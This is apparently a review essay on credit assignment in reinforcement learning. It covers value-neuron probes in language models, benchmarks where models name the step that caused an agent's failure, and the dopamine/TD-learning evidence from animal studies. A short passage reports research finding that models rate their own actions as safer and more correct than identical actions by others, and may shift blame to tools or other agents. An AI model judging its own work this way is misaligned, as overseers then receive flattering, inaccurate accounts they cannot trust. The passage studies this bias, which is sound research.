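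Training a probe to minimize the sum of squared TD errors can make its estimates rise at the wrong steps if it can adjust both estimates in each error. In the key-and-door task, the correct estimate jumps from 0.45 to 0.80 when the agent picks up the key, which adds 0.35² = 0.1225 to the sum. Spreading the same rise evenly over the fifty apple steps adds only 50 × 0.007² = 0.00245, so training would favor the gradual rise. Ordinary TD learning avoids this by holding the later estimate fixed while it updates the earlier one.

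Xu and colleagues mostly test the probe before the model has written any of its answer. They measure its AUC, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model goes on to answer correctly than to one the model gets wrong. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC stayed roughly level as they removed up to 99% of the neurons.

Predicting successfully from 1% of the neurons shows that those few are enough, but other neurons could also carry the information. If every neuron carried a copy, any 1% would do just as well. Better evidence that the information is concentrated in particular neurons is that probes trained on different datasets, and on related models, select many of the same ones.

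Some of the information may also be quite simple. Across four models and two benchmarks, value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the length of the question. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better:

| Benchmark, Qwen3.5-0.8B | Value neurons | Question length |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.63 | 0.65 |

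The listed settings hold out a fifth of the questions, which would be 100 for MATH500. Each AUC then has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so neither difference is conclusive. Comparing questions of the same length would be a useful next step.

The neurons also predict success after the model has done its reasoning. At the end of an answer, the AUC mostly stayed above 0.8 in the four models tested on another mathematics benchmark. But before the answer begins, the model has taken no actions to credit, and a single prediction of success at the end doesn't show which step was responsible.

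Some of these neurons seem to predict success even before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared a base model with two models trained from it by reinforcement learning. A little under half of each trained model's value neurons were also value neurons in the base model. Of the neurons selected in either the base model or a trained version, 28% to 29% were selected in both, against 0.5% expected by chance. A language model may learn to recognise hard questions just by predicting text.

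### Zeroing the neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model with 7 billion weights needs its value neurons. They set the top 1% in a single layer, about 36 of 3,584 neurons, to zero and measured the model's accuracy on MATH500, which was normally 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Neurons chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
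| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

Wanda is a standard method for finding the parts of a network that can be removed with little harm. Here, Xu and colleagues used it to select the neurons with the highest importance scores. They chose the next-token neurons the same way as the value neurons, but with a probe trained to predict the next token.

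The model clearly needs the value neurons to solve these problems, but it may not need the value they encode, because every later layer can read the same activations and may use them for something else. Zeroing the next-token neurons did no damage, even though a language model works by predicting the next token. Next-token information may be spread too widely for zeroing 1% of the neurons to matter, or large probe weights may be a poor guide to which neurons the network uses.

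Zeroing can also change an activation far more than the model's normal operation would. Suppose a neuron usually stays close to 40 and varies by 1. Setting it to zero moves it by 40 times its normal variation, and the damage may have little to do with the information in that variation. Replacing the activation with its average value, or with its value on another question, would be a gentler test. Xu and colleagues recognise that some value neurons may simply have large activations, and they compared value neurons with several known kinds of unusually important or active parts of a network. Zeroing the value neurons still did the most damage, but they made this comparison only in layer 2, while the largest drops were in layers 3 and 5.

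Xu and colleagues also found that zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 hurt reasoning much more than factual recall. Accuracy fell by 38 to 40 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks and by 16 on ARC. It rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another. They suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

Answer length could produce the same pattern. If the damage gives each step a 1% chance of ruining the answer, a 70-step answer would escape damage about half the time, which would reduce 75.2% to about 37%. A three-step factual answer would escape damage 97% of the time. We could separate these explanations by testing long answers that need little reasoning, such as long lists of facts.

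### What the filter removes

To find dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues divide each answer into paragraphs and use rollouts to estimate the chance of success before and after each one. They train another probe to predict the change. This comes closer to credit assignment than predicting success before the answer begins, because each change is tied to a particular paragraph.

However, they keep only paragraphs where the measured change is larger than 0.3, both for training and for testing the probe. In a successful run of the key-and-door task, this filter would keep the +0.35 at the pickup and discard the +0.20 at the door and all fifty zeros among the apples. A good score would therefore show that the probe can tell large gains from large losses, but not that it avoids detecting changes when nothing important happens, so an agent that confused the key with an apple could still pass.

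The researchers chose a threshold of 0.3 because it gave the best results of the four they tried. For the model with 7 billion weights, the average correlation across layers was 0.281 at this threshold and 0.152 at 0.1. They also show examples in which the activation of a single neuron, number 1517 in layer 5, peaks at a key insight and dips at a mistake. The examples are easy to understand, but they don't show how often the neuron does the same at unimportant steps.

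A search experiment comes closer to testing this. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four possible continuations, and the probe chose one. Across three models, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% with the probe, 66.1% with random choice, and 67.3% when the model judged its own candidates. The probe had to choose among ordinary paragraphs as well as decisive ones, so its scores must have carried some useful information about them. A more informative test would generate rollouts from all four candidates and check whether the probe picked the one with the highest success rate.

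In the abstract of "Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models", Xu and colleagues claim causal evidence that value neurons encode reward-related information, but where they discuss the interventions, they call them preliminary. Besides the problem of large activations, they do not know whether probes trained on different samples of answers would select the same neurons. They say that an independent replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results. They have not tested models with more than 32 billion weights.

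### Learning from reward within a prompt

A network that learns a new task from its prompt should be more likely to link outcomes to earlier steps, because it can't change its weights. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied a three-layer transformer that learns mazes this way. Each prompt recorded an exploration of a new maze, listing the starting state, action, next state and any reward for each move. The transformer then had to choose the best action from a given state. Fang and Rajan trained it with the correct actions as labels, so it learned from reward only within the prompt.

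Fang and Rajan studied a transformer that could usually go almost straight to the reward on a 5 × 5 grid after seeing it once. A linear probe could decode the value of the transformer's current state accurately, and was even more accurate when they defined value by straight-line distance to the reward instead of the number of moves. They concluded that the transformer had worked out the layout of the grid and was moving in the direction of the reward. The probe could decode value because value depends on distance, so its accuracy does not show that the transformer used value to choose its actions.

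The second kind of maze was a branching tree with 127 states. Here the probe could decode value reliably only within two or three steps of the reward, too close to guide the agent through the rest of the maze. Fang and Rajan instead found a strategy based on marking remembered moves. The best action is to go back towards the root of the tree except at the six states on the path from the root to the reward, where the agent has to turn left or right. The transformer seems to work as follows:

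1. As it processes the record, it connects moves with one another and marks those that lie on the path between the root and the reward.
2. When it has to act, it looks for a marked move involving its current state.
3. If it finds one, it uses the information stored there to turn left or right. Otherwise, it goes back towards the root.

A probe could decode from each remembered move whether it was on this path. Fang and Rajan then restricted which remembered moves the transformer could use in its final layer. Its choices remained good when it could use only on-path moves that involved its current state, and got worse when it could use only off-path moves.

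This comes closer to credit assignment than the other results, because the network marks particular earlier steps based on where the reward turned out to be and uses those marks when it acts. However, it marks moves along the path in both directions, so a step away from the reward gets the same mark as a step towards it, even though it made the reward harder to reach. The mark therefore identifies a useful place, and the network computes the right action from other information stored with the move. Fang and Rajan analysed only the best of the five transformers they trained in detail, so others might solve the maze differently.

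### Same value, different cause

We can test whether activations represent credit itself by keeping the value of a state fixed, changing which earlier action produced that value, and checking whether the activations change too. Suppose an agent finds a key in one room and a medal in another, takes both, and reaches a door. Only one of the items helps open the door, and which one varies between worlds. The prompt includes earlier runs in which the agent had just one item, so the agent can learn which one works. The door opens 80% of the time with the right item and 10% of the time without it.

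| First room | Second room | What opens the door | Value at the door | Visit that deserves credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Medal | Key | 0.80 | First |
| Key | Medal | Medal | 0.80 | Second |
| Medal | Key | Key | 0.80 | Second |
| Medal | Key | Medal | 0.80 | First |

The agent arrives at the door with both items every time, so neither its view nor its value depends on which visit deserves credit. We train a linear probe on its activations at the door to predict that visit. A probe that detects only value scores 50%, because the value is always the same. A probe that detects only where the key was, or one that always chooses the latest visit, also scores 50%.

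The probe should be linear because the correct answer depends on the combination of the items' order and which item works. The network might store both facts without combining them. A linear probe could not combine them itself, because no weighted sum of two yes-or-no answers can sort these four cases correctly. A more complex probe could, so its success would be weaker evidence that the network had combined them. We should also test the probe on new pairs of items, such as a rope and a lamp, so that it can't rely on what it learned about keys and medals.

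If the probe succeeds, we need to test whether the agent uses the information the probe found. We can give the agent another run with the same items in the same rooms, but hide the items and allow time to visit only one room. Before the agent chooses, we replace the part of its activations that the probe reads with the same part from a run in which the other visit deserved credit. If the agent uses this information, it should go to the other room. A change of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect.

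We should also check the credit with rollouts, in case the agent has found another way through the door. Removing the item that works should lower the agent's success rate by 0.70, and removing the other should change nothing. Finally, we can reduce the success rate with the right item from 0.80 to 0.40. The value decoded from the activations should then fall, but the credit probe should still identify the same visit.

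## Can a language model name the step that caused an outcome?

A language model can read the record of a finished task and say which step decided the result. Researchers call this failure attribution because they usually test it on tasks that went wrong. A developer whose agent failed after a hundred steps may want another model to find the mistake, and could also use the answer to train the agent. Most researchers check the model's answer against a person's label, while a few re-run the task from the step the model named.

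### Who&When and the decisive error

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 logs of failed tasks, each divided among several language-model agents. An algorithm generated the teams of agents behind 126 of the logs, and people designed the other teams by hand. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive error in each log. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition of the decisive error as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the task succeed. Whether a step fits that definition depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted correctly, but the annotators judged this by reading the logs.

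In one task, the agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent overlooked the film and counted the next one down in the top ten. At step 19, the team answered five instead of six. The label is step 16, because the table was correct and the final answer only repeated the mistake.

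Researchers score a model on how often it names the right agent and how often it names the exact step. Naming the agent is easier. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one log, so a model can pick the wrong step and still blame the right agent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the step accuracies first published for the Who&When benchmark were only 25.5% on one part and 8.8% on the other.

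### Three ways to ask

The simplest method gives the model the whole log at once. Another goes through the log in order and asks about one step at a time. Bisection asks which half of the log contains the decisive error, then which half of that half, until one step remains. Deng and colleagues tried all three on Who&When with three recent models and compared them with their own method, DeFA. These are the averages over the three models:

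| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.3% | 16.1% | 67.4% |
| Step by step | 44.6% | 24.3% | 60.3% |
| Bisection | 60.0% | 34.6% | 62.9% |
| DeFA | 70.5% | 50.5% | 69.9% |

In DeFA, the model first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then lists the steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces where each error came from and how later steps handled it, and judges which correction would have led to success. With the best of the three models, DeFA named the right agent in 72.3% of logs and the exact step in 52.7%, ahead of all seven other methods compared.

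DeFA's lead over the simplest method shrinks to 2.5 points if an answer within three steps counts as correct. Most of these methods usually find the right part of the log, and differ more in whether they pick the annotators' exact step. That may be good enough for debugging, but a three-step margin is too loose to test credit assignment. In the film task, a model could blame the final answer at step 19 and still be counted as correct.

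A larger successor, *Who&When Pro*, creates failures deliberately by replaying a successful run up to some step, injecting an error and letting the task continue. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the dataset keeps only errors that turn a success into a failure, which left 12,326 failed runs. DeFA, using the same model that did best on Who&When, found the exact step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text logs. Even asking about the whole log at once scored 69.7%.

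*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that these logs average 7.5 steps, compared with 22.2 in Who&When. An injected error may also stand out more than an agent's own mistake. The labels can also be wrong by chance. If an agent had a 30% chance of failing from a certain step anyway, and the builders ran each injection only once, a harmless change at that step would have a 30% chance of passing their filter.

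Researchers can also use labels from re-runs to train a specialized model. *AgenTracer* describes one with 8 billion parameters, trained on failures that researchers labelled by replaying runs and injecting errors. The model outperformed much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18%.

### Longer logs and longer delays

Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failures that arose without injected errors, in tasks such as coding, travel planning and using websites. The logs average 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps between the decisive error and the end. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the exact step in 7.6% of cases when asked about the whole log, 5.3% when going step by step, and 3.4% when using bisection. The best of five existing methods scored 13.2%, while the same five scored between 30.4% and 36.4% on Who&When with the same model. Zhang and colleagues' method, which retrieves suspicious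 steps and checks whether each one inherited its error from an earlier instruction, scored 24.1% on the new failures.

Bisection is less accurate on longer logs because they require more choices, and it can't recover from choosing the wrong half. If each choice is right 80% of the time, it finds the step in a 22-step log about 37% of the time and in a 156-step log about 20% of the time. The measured 3.4% is lower still, so the individual choices were probably harder too.

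Stronger models are somewhat more accurate. On a subset of 200 logs, GPT-5.6 Sol found 17.0% of the decisive steps when it read the whole log at once, and 30.0% with the new method.

These results don't show that delay itself is the problem. All six methods were more accurate on the group with the shortest logs than on any other group, but accuracy did not fall steadily across the longer groups, or consistently as the number of steps after the error increased. The groups also contain different mixtures of tasks, which may hide an effect of length or create the appearance of one. A cleaner test would insert more and more irrelevant steps between the error and the end of a single log.

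### When people disagree about the cause

Some of the models' apparent errors may come from unreliable labels. Zhang and colleagues had 22 computer science students annotate their logs. In 310 pairs of annotations of the same log, the two students agreed on the responsible role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, their chosen steps were more than 20 steps apart. The low agreement on steps makes a score of 24.1% less of a failure, but two experts then reviewed the disagreements, so the final labels should be more reliable than a single student's.

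Annotators can agree much better. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 for failures of coding agents, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Its annotators also wrote a correction for each labelled step and let the agent continue from there. The results suggest that the labelled steps were on a path to the failure but, according to the paper, do not prove that any step was the only cause.

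People may also disagree because "decisive" has several meanings. Suppose our agent walks past the key at step 10. At step 60 it reaches a gate that will shut behind it. Half the time it turns back for the key, but in this run it goes through. The Who&When definition selects step 10, the first mistake. *SearchAuditor* (2026) would too, because it tells its judges to choose the step that set the wrong path, even if the agent could still have recovered. Naagarajan and Streif look for the step that puts the goal out of reach, which comes closer to selecting step 60. Measured by value, the two steps are equally responsible. Walking past the key lowers the agent's chance of success from the 0.80 it would have had with the key to 0.45, and going through the gate lowers it to 0.10. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets several steps in a run count as causes.

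In some benchmarks, a rule that ignores the log can score very well. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. They replayed 596 failed runs and found a step that made the goal unreachable in only 66 of them. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and the step where it gave up is by convention the correct label. On three sets of these failures, always naming the last step was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, more often than GPT-4o. On failures with a verified decisive step, the same rule was barely better than chance.

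Another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, scored 41% on one of those sets, but 85% when the researchers specified in the prompt that giving up counted as the decisive step. It had apparently interpreted the logs well enough but applied a different definition of the decisive step. A judge can therefore score low while giving reasonable answers, or score high because it tends to choose late steps. On the part of Who&When with automatically generated teams, always naming the first step scores 15.9%, while published methods range from 12.5% to 51.6%. Several of those methods must therefore be using relevant information from the logs.

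### Re-running the task from the step a model names

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test a model's answer by acting on it. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, in which agents issue refunds, recall products and correct stock records. The simulation is deterministic, so they can restore its exact state before any step. They collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed, averaging 66 steps. Another model reads the whole run, learns that it failed but not why, and names one step and one replacement action. The original agent then continues from there five times without further help. It also continues five times from its own original action, as a placebo:

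causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action.

The placebo is necessary because an agent may succeed on a second try by chance. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps without changing anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time.

Across 13 models, causal repair ranged from 32.3 to 51.3 percentage points. None of the differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so their ranking means little. There were five failures that no model repaired. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1.

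In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. The models proposed these repairs:

| Proposed change | Models | Successes after the change | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 | 1 or 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last proposal was one step away from the most common answer, so a lenient label-based score would have counted it as correct, but the agent never succeeded after that change. The comparison is noisy, though, because it rests on five runs. With its original actions, the agent succeeded three times from step 42 and once from step 43.

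Canale and Soulis also compared repair with agreement, using the step that most of the other models chose as the label. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on agreement but eighth on repair, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.43. This probably understates how closely agreement and repair are related, because the repair ranking is unstable, with a reliability of 0.47 between two halves of the failures. Answers that matched the consensus repaired more (48.1 points) than other answers did (30.5 points). Because the labels came from models, the comparison does not measure how well human labels predict the result of a re-run.

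A successful repair does not prove that the step it replaced caused the failure. If our agent has left the key behind and is picking up apples, replacing its twentieth apple with a trip back for the key would raise its chance of success from 0.10 to 0.80, though picking up that apple was no worse than picking up any other. The repair shows that the model identified what was missing and a point where the agent could still get it. Canale and Soulis accept this. In their example, an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, and they count a repair at either step as correct.

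*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a measure that is closer to credit for the original action. It draws a new action from the agent's own policy at the chosen step and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. Its tests used artificial cases with known causes. Some methods don't re-run every task. *CausalFlow* (2026) checks a language model's proposed repairs by running them for programming and arithmetic problems, but for browsing tasks the only check is another model's prediction of whether the repair would work.

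### Spotting a mistake without tracing its effect

A model may find the right step only because that step contains an obvious error. If a log has a single wrong calculation, for example, the model can point to it without working out how it affected the result. On Who&When Pro, models often identified the faulty step without classifying its error correctly. DeFA's best accuracy was 80.3% for the exact step but 41.0% for the kind of error. Part of this gap could come from the benchmark's 18 error categories, some of which may overlap.

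We could test whether a model can name the step that caused an outcome by giving it logs that contain two equally visible mistakes, one of which the agent later repairs. Re-running the task with each mistake corrected separately would confirm which one affected the outcome. The repaired mistake should come first in half the logs. A model that only detects errors, or that always chooses the earlier or the later one, would then choose the harmful mistake about half the time.

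Hindsight can also make the task easier. Canale and Soulis had some models watch the same runs as they happened, without knowing how they would end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the model could let it proceed or replace it, but it could intervene only once per run. Of the four models tested both live and afterwards, three did about equally well in both conditions. The fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, repaired 45.2 points afterwards but only 30.6 live. In 40% of the runs it intervened before the step it later blamed, and its interventions usually made the agent read something, after which the agent could still repeat its original mistake.

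These tests reveal little about how training assigned credit to the agent's actions. In 41 of the 62 failures, the agent was not one of the 13 models diagnosing them, so those explanations came entirely from reading. A model that correctly explains its own failure may still make the same mistake in the next run, because its weights stay the same unless someone trains it on the explanation. An agent can also learn the right action through reward without being able to say why it works.

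### Using a model's judgement as a training signal

In *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, Pignatelli, Ferret and Rocktäschel (2024) have a language model divide a game into subgoals and judge whether each move achieves one. The agent could then get an extra reward for that move, long before the game's own reward arrives. They gave the model no examples or extra training, and compared its judgements with human annotations of recorded games from MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks. They describe the results as promising but preliminary. However, agreement with people doesn't establish that a subgoal matters, because the model and the annotators may share the same assumptions, such as that keys open doors.

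*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) makes a much stronger claim. Its method involves giving a general-purpose model yes-or-no questions about each step and using the probability that the step made progress as a reward. The same model scores fifty-step household tasks and shopping tasks, with one set of questions for each environment and no labelled steps. But as with process reward models, a step can get a high score and have an advantage of zero, so Zhang's advice to check such scores against re-runs also applies here.

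A safer approach uses the model's answer only to choose where to restart. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model tries to find the faulty step in its own incorrect solution, returns to that point, writes several new continuations and learns from the rewards they earn. Picking the wrong step wastes computation, but the rewards still come from real outcomes. The method consistently outperformed both GRPO and a version that restarted at random steps. Its advantage over random restarts suggests that the model's choice of step contained information that helped it learn.

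An explanation can also help an agent without changing its weights. Deng and colleagues added DeFA's diagnoses to a system that turns past runs into written instructions for later tasks, which raised its accuracy on new tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points. The diagnoses were therefore useful, but a diagnosis could contain good general advice and still name the wrong step.

### Do models judge their own runs differently?

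A model may be too lenient when it looks for its own mistakes. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that language models rate their own actions as safer and more correct than identical actions that the prompt does not attribute to them. The effect is strongest when the model acts and rates the action in the same turn. It is often much weaker when researchers test a model on actions it did not produce, so such tests can overstate how well a model judges itself.

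That evidence concerns how models rate actions, not how they choose a decisive step. A model that rates all its actions too highly could still rank them correctly and so identify the worst one. Restarting from steps the model chose itself has worked, which suggests that models keep some of this ability. We could measure the bias in attribution directly by showing a model its own failed run twice, once labeled as its own work and once as another agent's, and re-running the task from the step it blames each time. If the model avoids blaming itself, it should repair fewer failures when it believes the run is its own, perhaps because it blames a tool or another agent instead.

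## How far does the comparison with animal learning hold?

Neuroscientists infer which action a mouse credits for a reward from its behaviour and the activity of its neurons. They have borrowed many of their ideas from reinforcement learning, and researchers who study language models now use neuroscience terms such as "dopamine neurons". If brains and trained networks assign credit in similar ways, decades of animal experiments could help us decide what to look for in a network. But two systems can produce similar signals for different reasons, so each part of the comparison needs its own evidence.

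### Dopamine as a TD error

Neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine into many other parts of the brain. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared recordings of these neurons in monkeys with the TD error. The monkeys saw or heard a cue and then received fruit juice. Early in training, the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned what the cue meant, the burst came at the cue, and the juice caused no change in firing. If the experimenters withheld the juice, firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due.

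TD errors follow the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1 and we ignore discounting, the errors are:

| | At the cue | When the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, no juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

This resemblance doesn't show that dopamine causes learning. Better evidence comes from optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can switch them on or off. Starkweather and Uchida (2020), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, say that such experiments support the TD account in several ways. For example, rats normally learn little about a new cue if it always comes with an old one that already predicts the reward. But when Steinberg and colleagues (2013) stimulated dopamine neurons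 as the expected reward arrived, the rats did learn about the new cue. The reward would have come without that cue, so an artificial error signal was enough to make the rats credit a cue that deserved none.

However, a burst of dopamine doesn't indicate what deserves the credit. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine neuron activity in mice at six places in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward. The response to a rewarded cue had nearly the same shape at all six. If every connection in the region receives much the same signal, something else has to determine which ones change.

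### How long a synapse can wait

A synapse, the junction between two neurons, can keep a short record of its own activity. When it helps to activate the receiving neuron, it enters a state in which dopamine can strengthen it. Theorists write this as

change in strength = learning rate × trace × dopamine signal,

where the trace rises when the synapse is active and then fades. This is the biological counterpart of the eligibility trace in TD(λ), and it also favours recent events.

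Yagishita and colleagues (2014) measured the eligibility trace in slices of mouse striatum. They activated single synapses, released dopamine after various delays, and found that the synapses grew only if the dopamine came between 0.3 and 2 seconds later. Kaiwen He and colleagues (2015) found traces lasting a few seconds in slices of cortex, where noradrenaline and serotonin acted on them instead of dopamine.

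These synaptic traces are short-lived compared with many natural delays between an action and its reward. If a trace fades with a time constant of one second, it is down to 14% after 2 seconds, 2% after 4 seconds and 0.03% after 8. If an animal picked up a key and was rewarded for reaching the door a minute later, no trace would be left at the relevant synapses for the reward to act on.

A brain could bridge the delay between an action and its outcome in at least two ways. It could learn that intermediate events predict reward, as TD learning does, so that dopamine arrives soon after the action. It could also keep the action in memory until the outcome. In mice, neurons that send signals from the prefrontal cortex to the striatum fire in sequences that differ with the animal's choice and continue until after the outcome. Such a signal could keep the right synapses active long enough for dopamine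 to reach them.

### When the outcome belongs to an earlier choice

Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues (2025), in *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*, looked for such a memory in people. Twenty participants in a brain scanner repeatedly chose between two abstract shapes. Each shape led to one of two gift cards with a probability that drifted over time. The screen showed how many points each card was worth on that trial, so participants had to track which shape led to which card.

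In the direct condition, the card appeared 4 to 8 seconds after the choice that produced it. In the indirect condition, participants made another choice before they saw the result of the first one. If someone chose the circle on trial 5 and the square on trial 6, the card on trial 6 was the result of choosing the circle, but a learner who credits the latest choice would credit the square.

Witkowski and colleagues tested for this error by predicting each choice from all nine pairings of one of the last three choices with one of the last three outcomes. The pairings that predicted choices matched each outcome with the choice from the same trial in the direct condition, and with the choice from the trial before in the indirect condition. Participants therefore credited the right choice in both conditions, though less precisely in the indirect one.

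The researchers then trained a classifier to identify, from brain activity when the card appeared, which shape had caused it. In the direct condition, the classifier succeeded in the left lateral orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, and in the right hippocampus, which is important for memory. Results for the same regions on the opposite side of the brain were only marginally significant. This is close to the test proposed earlier for a network, which holds value constant and varies the cause. The two cards were about equally desirable and participants chose the shapes about equally often, so the classifier couldn't succeed by detecting value alone.

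In the direct condition, the latest choice is also the cause of the outcome, so the analysis might still have detected only a memory of that choice. In the indirect condition the two differ, and the same analysis found nothing significant in the brain areas the researchers had chosen in advance. They did find a signal for the choice whose outcome was still pending in the right frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, while participants were looking at the result of an earlier choice. On trials where that signal was clearer, the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus represented the correct cause more clearly when its outcome arrived. A different classifier, trained while participants passively looked at the shapes, could identify the cause from the left hippocampus even in the indirect condition.

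There is some evidence that the human brain brings back the specific cause when the outcome appears, which a TD error alone wouldn't do. But the experimenters told participants which choice each outcome belonged to, so the task tested whether people could apply a known rule. In the published reviews of the study by Witkowski and colleagues, one reviewer objected that people usually have to discover this structure for themselves. The reviewer also pointed out that a whole-brain search found a stronger effect in the medial orbitofrontal cortex in the indirect condition, so the main analysis may have missed an important area.

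### Looking forward or looking back

Jeong and colleagues (2022) challenged the idea that dopamine signals a TD error. They proposed that animals look back from a reward and learn what tends to come before it. They called their model ANCCR, short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

The agent that takes the key half the time shows the difference. Looking forward, 80% of its pickups lead to a reward. Looking back, 88.9% of its rewards follow a pickup. An animal that stores the backward figure can still work out the forward one with Bayes' rule:

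P(reward after key) = P(key before reward) × P(reward) / P(key) = 0.889 × 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.80.

ANCCR and hindsight credit assignment both use the backward probability, but ANCCR has its own rules for learning it and its own account of what dopamine does.

In one test, Jeong and colleagues gave mice drops of sugar water at random times. If each drop is a surprise, the TD error should start high and stay the same, or fall a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew with experience, though this may have been because the mice were learning to recognise the drop as a reward. They also looked for the response to move gradually back from the reward to the cue, as it does in simple TD models, and did not see it. Amo and colleagues (2022) did see a gradual shift in their own mice.

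### Extra rewards with and without a warning

Qian and colleagues used a test called contingency degradation, in which extra rewards arrive without the cue. They trained mice that water followed odour A on 75% of the trials where it appeared and never followed odour B. The remaining 40% of trials had neither odour nor water. The researchers then gave some mice water on 75% of these empty trials. Other mice got the same extra water, but a third odour, C, preceded it.

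A common measure of contingency subtracts the chance of reward without odour A from the chance with it. Both groups of mice started at 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 and fell to 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The share of rewards that followed odour A was also the same in both groups, at one half. Yet the mice that got water without warning licked less in response to odour A, while those that had odour C to warn them kept licking as before. The dopamine response to odour A also fell much more without the warning.

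TD learning can explain this if the model includes the time between trials. The TD error at odour A is the value once the odour appears minus the value just before it. Suppose the delay between an odour and its water halves the water's value, and the wait for the next trial halves it again. If we ignore later trials, the values are:

| | Value just before odour A | Value at odour A | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
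| No extra water | 0.075 | 0.375 | +0.300 |
| Extra water after odour C | 0.150 | 0.375 | +0.225 |
| Extra water without warning | 0.225 | 0.375 | +0.150 |

Odour A means the same thing in each row, but it is less of an improvement when water could arrive at any moment anyway. Odour C makes the extra water less immediate, so it raises the earlier value less.

The model worked only because Qian and colleagues chose a suitable description of the time between trials. A version with no states for that period predicted no change in either group, and a version with perfect timing predicted a fall in both. This flexibility makes TD learning hard to rule out, because a failed prediction may mean only that the researchers gave the model the wrong states.

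### Erasing a memory with rewards

Proponents of the backward model have since tested one of its predictions. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) trained mice on two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar water half the time. They then stopped giving sugar water after tone A. During this phase, one group of mice heard only tone A, while another also heard tone B, which was still followed by sugar water half the time.

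Both groups stopped licking in response to tone A, but the backward model predicts that they will remember different shares of rewards as having followed it. At first, that share is one half. If the mice then hear only tone A and get no rewards, they have no new rewards to look back from, so the remembered share stays at one half. They stop licking because rewards have become rare. Mice that also hear tone B keep getting rewards, none of which follow tone A, so their remembered share falls towards zero.

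After stopping all rewards for a while, Jeong and colleagues resumed them for both tones. The mice that had heard only tone A started licking to it again within a few trials. The other mice relearned it about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. In another group, the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons for five seconds whenever a reward followed tone B. These mice relearned tone A quickly, as if the rewards after tone B had not erased anything.

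A rival explanation is that mice treat the period without rewards as a new situation and keep the old memory for later. To test this, the researchers gave some mice five days of tone A without rewards, followed by separate days of tone B with rewards. These mice had stopped responding to tone A before tone B was introduced, so under this explanation the old memory should have been preserved, but they still relearned tone A slowly. TD-trained recurrent networks did not reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

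This is good evidence that a reward can change what an animal remembers about a cue that was absent at the time. Its implications for TD learning in general are less clear. Jeong and colleagues found that one older model based on prediction errors could explain the first two groups, and they accept that it might have failed on the dopamine experiment because of details in how they implemented it. The new result also does not remove the difficulty that Qian and colleagues found, since their two groups behaved differently even though odour A preceded the same share of rewards in both.

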